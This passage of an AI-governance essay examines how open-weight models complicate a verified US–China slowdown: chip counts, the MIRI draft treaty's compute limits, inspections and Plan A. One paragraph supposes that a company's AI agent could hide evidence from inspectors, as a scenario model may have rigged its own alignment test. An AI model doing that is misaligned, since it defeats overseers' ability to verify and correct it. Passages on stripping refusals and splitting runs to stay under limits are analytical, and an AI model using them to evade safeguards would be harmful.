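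The United States and China could probably leave other countries out of a pause of about a year without much risk that one of them would take the lead. In a pause of three years or more, a bloc like Europe might well reach the level where the two countries had stopped, and if it published the resulting model, everyone would have it.

Holding most of the chips does much less to prevent misuse. A single company in a country outside the agreement could run a version of Kimi K3 that doesn't refuse requests on 64 chips and sell access worldwide. Even an agreement signed by every government wouldn't prevent all misuse, because a private group could run the same model in a warehouse, on a cluster too small for most chip registration schemes to cover. But leaving countries out makes misuse easier and cheaper, and it gives developers somewhere to publish better models.

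A few well-equipped countries could therefore break the restraint on new open weights with models that lag behind the frozen frontier, because they would only need to beat the best weights already public. The two powers would need the agreement of the countries in the table, most of Europe and probably Japan. That may be easier to get than it sounds. In *AI 2027* itself, India, Israel and Russia join European leaders in demanding a pause. Kokotajlo's team has also moved beyond the two-country deal. Its July 2026 plan, Axios reported, calls for an agreement between "all major world powers" that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China.

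## What inspectors can verify when weights are public

Even if every country with many AI chips signed an agreement, each would want proof that the others were keeping it. Inspectors could provide some by counting chips, visiting datacentres and checking what runs there. This is easiest when a model exists only on its developer's machines, because once the weights are public, copies can run in places inspectors don't know about.

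An appendix to *AI 2027* lists four ways to verify a US–China deal. The two countries could rely on spies and satellites. They could switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it, or fit the chips with devices that report what they are computing. They could also use lie detectors to ask officials whether their country was cheating, if AI had by then made the detectors reliable.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further and draft a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt superintelligence development, for decades if necessary. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications a computer performs.

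| Training run | Size | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any permitted training | Above 10^22 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The top limit is strict. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

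Choussat and Khoja's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a simpler scheme called "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would each work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computing jobs.

### Counting the chips

To count the world's AI chips, inspectors would start with the factories, because very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. AI Frontiers proposes requiring the leading producers to hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare these records with the chips that each country declares to calculate how many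 are missing.

The count would miss smuggled chips, because they don't appear in public records. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably reached China illegally. China has its own small but growing chip industry, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories.

Open weights make small errors in a chip count more serious, though they don't make the count harder. A million H100s is only about 5% of the world's AI compute, which by *AI 2027*'s reasoning is too little to win a secret race soon. But it is enough for about 15,000 installations of the size Moonshot recommends for serving Kimi K3. A count accurate enough to prevent a secret race could still leave many chips free to run public models undetected.

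### Locating them

Inspectors would then match chips to buildings, using compulsory reports from owners, sales records, satellite images and electricity data. This works very well for large sites. Ten thousand H100s draw 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and a site that size has substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect. But sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

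The table shows how soon Scher and colleagues expect to find clusters of each size. The last column gives the time each cluster would need to reach the draft's limit on further training if it ran at half of the chip's peak speed, which is their optimistic assumption.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | When authorities should have found it | Time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 17 minutes |
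| 10,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 28 hours |
| 100 | Day 100 | 12 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 73 days |
| 1 | Never | 3.2 years |

The draft's deadlines conflict. Its articles give countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but an appendix allows two years to find those between 16 and 100. The longer deadline looks more realistic, since the MIRI team expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

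Chips could also report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a chip that exchanges signals with servers around the world, so that the delays show roughly where it is. But each chip would sign its messages with a secret key, and an owner who extracted the key could fake the location. Existing chips would need better protection before governments could rely on the reported locations.

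The MIRI team chose the 16-chip threshold mainly with training in mind. Training a new model at the 10^24 limit would take two years on that many chips. But the threshold also determines who can run a public model without registering. A server with eight H200 chips, enough to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro, calculates about as fast as eight H100s and has 1,128 GB of memory. The draft also sets a memory threshold of 1,280 GB. The server is below both thresholds, so its owner would not have to register it.

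By contrast, Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1,560 GB, so anyone who held them all in fast memory would have to register. The MIRI team included the memory limit to prevent people from spreading a secret training run over many small sites, but it would also cover owners of the largest open models. An owner could stay under the limit by compressing the weights further, but that would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

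### Checking what the chips run

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they have to find out what it is doing. The simplest check is whether it is switched on. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a complete shutdown the most reliable option but an extremely damaging one, because it would also end every useful service that runs on AI chips. If the chips stay on, inspectors have to distinguish training from inference.

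One way to check compliance is to account for the operator's computing time. The operator records every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to see whether the results match the records. They then add up the hours the records don't explain. If those hours are too few for a banned training run, the operator has probably complied. Inspectors would need a datacentre that both countries trust to rerun the jobs, and building one is hard. *Article VII*, a variant of the MIRI draft's rules on chip use, has an international agency rerun the jobs at its own facility.

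Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Thousands of chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates, while a model answering questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models for users but couldn't efficiently join a much larger training run.

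*AI 2027* favours monitoring devices on the chips. A sealed box would hold the chip and a second processor that checks whether the chip's work complies with the treaty. Both countries would design the device and supervise its installation, and inspectors would return to check for tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

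How soon all this could work depends on how much secrecy governments insist on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from Oxford, judges that rules on datacentre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. It deliberately assumes difficult conditions, in which training works almost as well when spread across many small datacentres, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for work they won't show to foreigners. It proposes combining special verification hardware in datacentres with a jointly checked datacentre that can process confidential data.

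AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown could start without any of this, if governments accept less secrecy. Many AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments. Inspectors could read those logs, look first at the jobs that use the most compute, and question the people who started them. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised and check that no agent starts a training run. The companies would lose trade secrets, but according to the proposal, rival states can steal most of those anyway.

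I find this more convincing as a way to start quickly than as a permanent system. It would give engineers the years they need to build the hardware. But the proposal would let inspectors search a company's records with the company's own AI agents, which is risky. Such an agent might hide evidence, much as DeepCent-2 may have rigged its own alignment test, so inspectors who suspected a company's model would need to bring their own agents.

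These methods should work about equally well whether or not the company publishes its models. In *AI 2027*, Agent-0 takes 10^27 FLOP to train, which would occupy 390,000 H100s for a month at MIRI's assumed speed. Such a run would show up in the power supply and job records at DeepSeek as clearly as at OpenAI. Chinese developers may be somewhat harder to inspect because they use smuggled chips and rent datacentres abroad, but a closed Chinese company could do the same. A company that already publishes its methods also has fewer secrets to lose by letting inspectors in.

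To check how people use a closed model, Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the weights inside one datacentre under strong security and closely monitoring that datacentre. This only works if inspectors know about every copy, so it fails as soon as the developer publishes the weights.

A note to the training limits in the MIRI draft concludes that, with many large models already released, stopping people from using them is not feasible but stopping large modifications is. This was a reasonable compromise in August 2025, when existing models did not seem able to do much of the work of building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also warn that if someone trains a model that can cause a catastrophe just by running, an agreement will have to control inference too, with more invasive inspections. Kimi K3's hacking skills are far from catastrophic, but the compromise looks weaker with each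 open-weight release.

The treaty chips in *AI 2027* are the one exception. They run only treaty-compliant AI, so they would block downloaded copies of older open models without anyone having to find the copies. But people could still run those models on old chips that owners had kept out of the exchange. AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so the old stock would shrink, but a group that wanted to run one model could keep a few servers going for longer. In the scenario, superintelligences also design the treaty chips, and a slowdown would need the chips much earlier.

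### How large a fine-tuning run is

A rule of thumb gives the approximate compute of a training run:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which implies 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, close to MIRI's figure. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, and we can use that number to estimate how much compute different kinds of fine-tuning would take.

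| Training run | Compute in FLOP | H100-hours | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 10,000 examples of obeying harmful requests (10 million tokens) | 6 × 10^18 | 2 | No oversight |
| Kimi K3 on specialist texts (1 billion tokens) | 6 × 10^20 | 175 | No oversight |
| Kimi K3 on a dataset the size of Olmo 3's (20 billion tokens) | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3,500 | Needs approval |
| Kimi K3 on 400 billion tokens of another model's answers | 2.5 × 10^23 | 70,000 | Ban |
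| DeepSeek-V3 from scratch | 3 × 10^24 | 840,000 | Ban |
| Agent-0 in *AI 2027* | 10^27 | 280 million | Ban |

The training run that removes refusals would have to be about 1,600 times larger to need approval and 16,000 times larger to be banned. Lowering the limits wouldn't help much, because limits low enough to catch it would also cover ordinary work by students and small companies. Abliteration, the more common method, needs almost no training.

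The ban does cover the most ambitious modifications. Training Kimi K3 on 400 billion tokens, the upper end of Lambert's estimate of what Moonshot or MiniMax might have collected from Claude, would exceed the limit. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an imagined attacker with a seven-figure budget, and most of what it imagined would also exceed the limit. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, which at MIRI's assumed speed is nearly 18 times the limit.

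That speed is optimistic. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips that calculate as fast as the H100, roughly three times as many as in the table. At DeepSeek's efficiency, the million dollars would still buy nearly six times the limit, and reaching the limit would cost about $170,000 instead of $56,000. Either amount is small for a government or a criminal group.

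Whether inspectors notice such a run depends on where it takes place. Under the draft, most large clusters would be in registered facilities, where a customer renting chips would need approval for any run above 10^22 FLOP. Someone who owned 16 H100s would not have to register them, and could reach the ban's 10^23 FLOP threshold in 73 days, or in seven or eight months at DeepSeek's efficiency. The 16-chip threshold is therefore much better at preventing violations of the ban on new models than of the ban on further training of existing ones.

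Limited memory would prevent some of these secret runs. Fine-tuning every weight takes several times as much memory as running the model, so an unregistered cluster couldn't do this with V4-Pro. But people often train a small add-on and leave the main weights unchanged, which takes far less memory. The cluster could also fine-tune a smaller model.

Slow wiring between groups of chips wouldn't prevent fine-tuning a released model either. The wiring rule stops frontier training because that needs thousands of chips working together. But a single group of 128 H100s with fast internal connections could reach 10^23 FLOP in about nine days without sending anything to another group.

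The limits also apply to single runs, so a developer could split a large project into many small runs and stay below the limit each time unless inspectors add up all the training on the same weights. Inspectors could do this inside a registered datacentre, but not when strangers pass modified copies to one another. Under whole-lab inspection, inspectors would instead measure how much more capable fine-tuning made a model and forbid its release if the increase was too large. They wouldn't need to add up runs, but the test applies only to companies that admit inspectors, and people outside those companies presumably made many of the uncensored models on Hugging Face.

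### Finding hidden sites

Governments would use satellites, spies and informers to look for undeclared sites. The MIRI draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It also allows "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, at most 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. Officials waiting for access may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

A serious weakness of the inspections is that the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. An Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and those countries are its first two members. A refusal would look suspicious, and the draft permits other countries to respond to a superintelligence project with sanctions, cyberattacks and even military strikes. But governments would probably rather have a way to check a suspicion before taking such steps.

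These tools are suited to detecting a secret national project. A large one needs thousands of chips and a big staff, any of whom might talk. Gan's calculation of how much monitoring a joint pause needs, an amount that rises over time, also concerns a project big enough to catch up with the leader. A criminal with one server has hardly anyone to inform on him, and 20 inspections a year would make little difference if there were thousands of such servers.

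Open weights also change what inspectors can infer from finding a copy of a model. In *AI 2027*, any copy of Agent-2 on a Chinese machine proves that someone stole it. Anyone could legally download Kimi K3, so finding it on an unregistered server would not prove theft. If the cluster was small enough, the owner might not have broken any rule.

Because the original is public, the inspector could at least compare the owner's copy with it to see whether anyone had altered the weights. But small alterations would be legal, and the comparison wouldn't reliably show how much compute went into them. To find that out, the inspector would need the training records, which the owner could have deleted. AI Frontiers cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads on each other's bases for more than two decades as an encouraging precedent, but weights, unlike a warhead, can be in many places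 at once.

### Watching research

Limits on compute become less effective as algorithms improve. According to Scher and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22, which is about a week on 16 H100s. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven.

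The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans research on training across scattered sites, which would help people avoid inspection. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

Whole-lab inspection is more practical than it sounds while only a few companies do frontier research. The MIRI team estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Inspectors could follow the most important research directly by reading the companies' code and messages.

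Open weights let many more people work on improving AI models. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a large company, but someone with a public model and a few chips can study how to fine-tune it, run it more cheaply or connect it to better tools. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025. Most of them pose no danger to an agreement, but inspectors couldn't interview them all to find the few who do.

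Watching people would also be less useful if AI did the research, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. A rule against AI research would then have to cover what models do when they run, which inspectors can't observe when the weights are public. The shortage of chips for experiments would still slow a small group down. But the research ban would be very hard to enforce if developers had already published a model that could do AI research, which is another reason the MIRI team insists on stopping before anyone trains one.

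### What published models reveal

Publishing the weights also gives inspectors information they would otherwise have to negotiate for. CAISI and UK AISI could test GLM-5.2 for hacking skills because Z.ai had released its weights. With a closed model, a foreign government must ask the company for access, and the company might offer a weaker version or use filters that block test questions. Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals, repeat a test as often as necessary and let other experts check the result.

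The files also show how many parameters a model has. If the developer reports the number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate the training compute, as with DeepSeek-V3 above. Scher and colleagues plot the training compute of leading models against their proposed limits, but they have confident estimates for only some of the models because public data is lacking. A treaty that limits training compute would be easier to negotiate if every company published as much as DeepSeek did for V3.

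Technical reports also help with research monitoring. The reports for DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 list 199, 177 and 168 contributors, or 544 people if nobody appears twice. That gives inspectors a good list of people to interview at three of China's leading developers. Scher and colleagues could not find comparable figures for Anthropic or xAI.

These checks cover only what a company chooses to publish. Inspectors can't determine from the weights how many tokens the developer used, so a false figure would be hard to expose. Nor can they use the weights to detect a better model that the company has kept to itself. During a pause, every developer would stop releasing new models, and outsiders couldn't tell a company that had stopped training from one that was training in secret. A cheater could give itself away by publishing a model that was clearly too good, but it would have a strong incentive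 not to publish one.

A pause would probably also lead to fewer technical reports. The MIRI draft forbids countries from publishing prohibited research, and a detailed report on a better training method would fall under that rule. Developers would have to give such information to inspectors in confidence. To learn about unreleased models, inspectors would need the kind of access AI Frontiers proposes, at DeepSeek and Moonshot as much as at OpenAI and Anthropic.

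## Whether a deal needs a closed Chinese counterpart

In *AI 2027*, inspectors would have had only one important Chinese developer to visit, the state-directed DeepCent. In 2026, they would have to visit at least DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi. These companies compete with one another, and most publish their weights. China would not have to build something like DeepCent before it could join a slowdown, because a deal needs only one part of what makes DeepCent closed.

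### Three meanings of "closed"

DeepCent withholds its weights and keeps its research secret. It is also the only project the Chinese government is accountable for. A developer can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* distinguishes open models from transparent companies, which disclose significant information about their practices. It describes IBM and AI21 Labs as both open and very transparent, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as "quite opaque" even though they release weights (Stanford University, 2025). The underlying index covers energy use as well as research, so DeepSeek can score badly on it despite publishing a detailed technical report on V3.

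| | DeepCent in *AI 2027* | Leading Chinese developers in 2026 | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Withheld | Mostly published | Withheld for advanced models |
| Research | Secret | Partly published | Almost all published |
| Developers | One state-run project | Several competing companies | Existing companies under national regulators |

### What one closed project would make easier

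The best argument for a closed counterpart is that a government can trade only what it can withhold. Beijing can't offer to take back Kimi K3, because other people have already downloaded the weights. If Chinese companies published everything they built, a promise from Beijing not to use some ability would be worth little, since anyone else could still use it.

But a slowdown is mainly about models that don't exist yet, and Beijing can still promise that its companies won't train or publish those. Open releases even give China something to bargain with, since an American government planning a pause would want them to stop and might make concessions in return. DeepCent could offer to stop training, but it couldn't make this second offer because its models are already closed.

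The number of developers is a more serious problem, because a single release is enough to make a model public for good. If each developer has a probability p of publishing or leaking a forbidden model in a given year, the chance of at least one breach among n developers in t years is

chance of a breach = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is 5%, one developer has a 14% chance of a breach over three years, and the chance that at least one of six developers has a breach is 60%. The 5% is illustrative, and the formula assumes the companies are independent, though a strict law or one harsh punishment would make all six more careful at once.

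China seems able to impose such a law. Friedman, a critic of the AI Futures Project's plan, writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the Chinese state has considerable capacity to direct companies. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) reports that China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41% of the models people download from the site come from Chinese companies. If China can keep its citizens off the site, it could presumably also order its companies to stop uploading to it.

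A state-run project also has the disadvantage that the government would be inspecting itself. Competing companies, by contrast, have a reason to report a rival that breaks the rules, so the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, suggests having them audit one another. DeepCent has no domestic rival that could report it. Audits by rivals work best against a company that cheats without its government's knowledge. If Beijing ordered the cheating, the other Chinese companies would probably keep quiet, and foreigners would have to discover it.

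A slowdown requires only that governments control dangerous AI work, which they can do without owning the companies. A reader commenting on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project post that announced the plan, argues that a deal with China may be incompatible with privately owned AI companies. In the reader's view, a government that believed superintelligence was near and dangerous would hardly leave it in private hands, and one that didn't believe this would have no reason for a deal. The reader is probably right that a crisis would create pressure for governments to take over the companies.

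### The deal in AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027* around DeepCent, but its own recommendation needs no such project. In Plan A, an alarmed American president proposes joint regulation of AI to China in the late 2020s, and China accepts. The scenario assumes that America makes wise choices, while other countries pursue their interests as they normally would. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), in which Alexander explains the plan, and *A Short Summary of AI 2040* describe the main steps:

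1. Both countries declare their AI chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and move nearly all of them into datacentres that the other side can audit.
2. The world stops training new models while negotiations continue. In the scenario this lasts for about six months in 2029.
3. Training resumes below a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount.
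4. In the mid-2030s they pause again at about the level of the best human experts, and use those models to work on alignment until around 2040.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all keep training and selling models under this regime. Each country regulates its own companies and everyone can verify what the others are doing, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The two governments must agree on the rules, but neither has to merge its companies.

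To discourage either country from leaving the deal, each builds its new datacentres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. The plan calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

In a hypothetical example set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new abilities on the job. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it because a safety test done before release would not cover what the model might learn later. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi Jinping finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

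*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on LessWrong, quotes this passage as evidence that the plan has no real procedure for settling disputes. Two countries that could each wreck the other's economy would want to know what steps would come before either did so. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one, and invited better proposals. The criticism is fair, but a closed counterpart wouldn't solve the problem. The presidents would have had the same argument about DeepCent, although the Americans might not have known there was an issue to raise.

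They know because the plan's central rule is "total research transparency". Frontier companies publish nearly all their code, algorithms and experimental results as they go. Outsiders can buy computing time in the research datacentres and run their own experiments on unfinished models. The weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items stay inside, where even the company's own researchers can't view them directly.

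The datacentres enforce this by capping outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. At that rate, the 2.5-terabyte file that Chinese spies steal in *AI 2027* would take 29 days to copy if nothing else used the connection, and nearly eight years if the thief used only 1% of it to avoid notice. The cap alone wouldn't stop a theft, but it would give the people watching the traffic much longer to notice one.

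### Why secret research makes a deal harder

Drawing on experience of assessing leading AI companies, a METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that someone who can see how a company trains its models can check whether it is following the rules. METR did not have that access. It had to justify each question in advance, lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

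Secrecy does help a slowdown in one way, by keeping new algorithms away from hidden projects. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements, but it calls the figures very rough and says its authors aren't security experts.

| Arrangement | What outsiders see | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research | 67% |
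| Filtered transparency | Reports that both sides have approved and partly redacted | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site and can't send messages out | 14% |

Some progress stays with a company even when it publishes its research, because that progress depends on things like large datasets. Under filtered transparency, nearly half of the progress leaks, because guards can't stop researchers from remembering what they worked on. Reducing the leak to 14% requires confining the researchers and trusting the auditors inside, since nobody outside could check the auditors' conclusions. Two governments that don't trust each other would find that very hard to accept. Kokotajlo's team chose openness because it fears bad regulation more than hidden projects.

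In a discussion that followed the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter wanted AI research to be as secret as military radar research, with Chinese officials permanently present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another asked what would happen if someone then discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know the method and each could use it in secret. The first commenter replied that this would still be better than letting the whole world have the method, but expected extinction within three years either way. If so, secrecy might delay the discovery, but it wouldn't keep the deal in place afterwards.

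Open research would be a bigger change for China's government than for its AI companies. Friedman thinks the Chinese state is poorly suited to independent audits, honest disclosure of military work and outside limits on the Party's discretion. Publishing weights doesn't change that. Chinese companies already publish some of their research, so under Plan A they would mainly have to withhold weights, whereas American companies would have to reveal research they now keep secret.

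### What Plan A would lose without its ban

Plan A allows no further advanced open-weight models. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* quotes the scenario's two main reasons. A hidden project could use published weights to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Terrorists could remove a published model's refusals and use it to design a biological weapon, and such weapons are much easier to use than to defend against.

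According to the critique on LessWrong, the ban would leave people with almost no private way to use AI. By its account, Plan A limits computing that keeps no record of users' requests to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion could run with full records. The private share would be about a millionth of the total. An open-weight model on someone's own machine avoids this monitoring, and a small company could offer its customers the same privacy.

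One of Plan A's authors answered that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban", meaning that it would still be better than the alternatives proposed so far. Another commenter predicted that, without the ban, terrorists would engineer pandemics. An author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that the defences built in the scenario in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes.

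That is a very large concession, because the plan would lose much of its protection against misuse. It would have to rely on defences being ready before the public models became dangerous, while the ceiling on capability is supposed to rise quickly in those years.

It would also lose time against hidden projects. Alexander reports that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But if companies published models at the level of the best human experts, the hidden project could start from there. In the scenario's default forecast, superintelligence follows only two months after AI that outperforms those experts. The time a hidden project would need depends heavily on how research speed changes with compute:

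- If speed is proportional to compute, a project with 1.5% of the compute behind that forecast would need about 11 years.
- If quadrupling compute only doubles the speed, as Gan assumes, it would need about 16 months.

China's hidden chips would probably be less than 1.5% of the leading project's compute, so both times may be underestimates. Still, 16 months is far less than the decade Plan A sets aside for alignment.

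The plan would also become less reversible. Destroying the datacentres after a breakdown is meant to set AI back, but it wouldn't delete weights that people had already downloaded. Friedman reports that the people who wrote the plan put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48%.

These losses grow as the models improve. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* says a leak of weights wouldn't "necessarily" be fatal, but that strong security will probably be needed once AI matches top human experts. Plan A might still work with some open releases in 2029, but probably not by the mid-2030s, unless the defences against biological weapons had turned out very well.

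Even with the ban, old open models would remain a problem because the research is public. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that people could use newly published techniques to upgrade weights that are already out. Someone with Kimi K3 could keep improving it with ideas from the world's best laboratories. The plan's main answer is to stop companies from discovering dangerous techniques. The team had also hoped that companies would do less of this research if they had to share the results. But according to another commenter, Romeo Dean said on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. The plan therefore depends as much on the shared rules on research as on its ban on weights.

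### Which side has a reason to sign

In *AI 2027*, China wants a mutual slowdown because it fears it will never catch up. Plan A relies on the same fear. The United States is well ahead in 2029, so China would gain from what Alexander calls "an enforced tie".

The LessWrong critic doubts that China would see it this way. The critic puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots, drones and many other technologies. China would want such an invasive deal only if the American lead lasted, eight months were enough for the United States to dominate, and Chinese leaders recognised this in time. The critic is unsure of all three. If each had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that China would have this motive would be one in eight.

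The author who replied accepted that the argument would be significantly weaker if China caught up or didn't see the danger in a small gap. But the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so a shrinking American lead would make it more plausible that the US would ask for one. The critic agreed with this.

The reply gives a reason Washington might ask for a deal, but China would still have to accept it. As the gap closes, China has less to fear from continuing the race. A deal might be easiest to reach, but also hardest to enforce, when the two are so close that neither expects to win. In Gan's model, a joint pause never holds if the follower has as much compute as the leader.

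Friedman sees a deeper conflict over who gains. Plan A would attract China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Chinese leaders might understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists "America would never do it" first among the criticisms it collects. Friedman reports that the plan's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening.

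Anthropic's *2028 AI Leadership* argues that a large American lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. That may be true of talks among experts, but relying on such a lead to bring about a slowdown has the same weakness as Plan A, because a leader that feels secure has little reason to stop.

China might also sign a deal just to slow America down. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that this would be a gain in itself, so China might join and run a secret project as well. The team gives such a project less than a 10% chance of victory, but China would benefit from the American slowdown even if the project failed. This strategy would be more attractive if the deal let Chinese companies keep releasing open models, because they could win users around the world while the deal held back their American competitors.

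Both governments might have a reason to sign that doesn't depend on who is ahead. The Wire China argues that open-weight AI makes cooperation more feasible because its risks cross borders easily. A criminal with a copy of Kimi K3 stripped of its safeguards can attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. Some prominent Chinese scientists also fear losing control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao on existential risk, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. But these scientists' warnings don't show what the Party's leaders would give up.

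### The dialogue of September 2026

The United States and China began modest cooperation in September 2026, although China had no equivalent of DeepCent. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement on 26 September, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

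The two governments talked despite open weights and many competing developers. But a channel and a dialogue don't limit what anyone may train or publish, and a slowdown would require far more of both sides.

The timing gives little support to the idea that a closing gap makes Washington want to slow down. American policymakers had spent the summer worrying about Kimi K3. Yet the day after the announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and a few days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. His government apparently preferred to respond to a shrinking lead by speeding up. Shared fear of accidents explains an incident channel better than either side's fear of losing the race.

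Such a channel would work less well for open models, because their developers have no records of how people use them. If someone attacks a company with a modified copy of GLM-5.2, Z.ai may know no more about it than the victim does, and Beijing would have little to report.

The next step could be an agreement to test models before release. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* calls this the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. It suggests applying international rules to systems that take at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP to train and have abilities well beyond the previous state of the art.

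Near-frontier open models would probably escape such rules. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the lower limit, roughly 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. A model that trails the frontier by several months also can't be well beyond the state of the art. The two governments could agree to test the most powerful closed models and leave out the open ones, even though nobody can recall an open model after its release.

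## Rules for open weights that a slowdown could adopt

A company that has stopped training can still publish models it has already built, so a slowdown needs rules for both training and releasing weights. A joint rule would bind American companies too. OpenAI has published gpt-oss, and Google has a successful series of open models, Gemma, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes. By Raschka's December estimate, Amazon's Ergo was only 84 days behind Moonshot's best model.

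The two governments could choose among at least five rules, or combine several. None would recall the copies people have already downloaded.

| Rule | Who must agree | What it stops | What it leaves untouched | How people would evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | The US, China and any other country with a developer near the threshold | New public weights above the line | Models just below the line | Publishing from a country outside the deal, or staging a leak |
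| Fixed delay | The same countries | Release before defenders have had time to prepare | Everything after the delay ends | Starting the clock early with an unfinished version |
| Mandatory testing | The same countries, which must also accept common tests | Release of models that fail | Abilities nobody tested for | Training a model to do badly on the tests |
| Limits on hosting and commercial use | Countries with large cloud companies | Cheap, easy rental | People who run models on their own chips | Renting from a foreign host |
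| No limit, with spending on defence | Nobody | Some attacks, but no releases | Dangers that take years to defend against | Attacking organisations that haven't installed the fixes |

### A ceiling on what companies may publish

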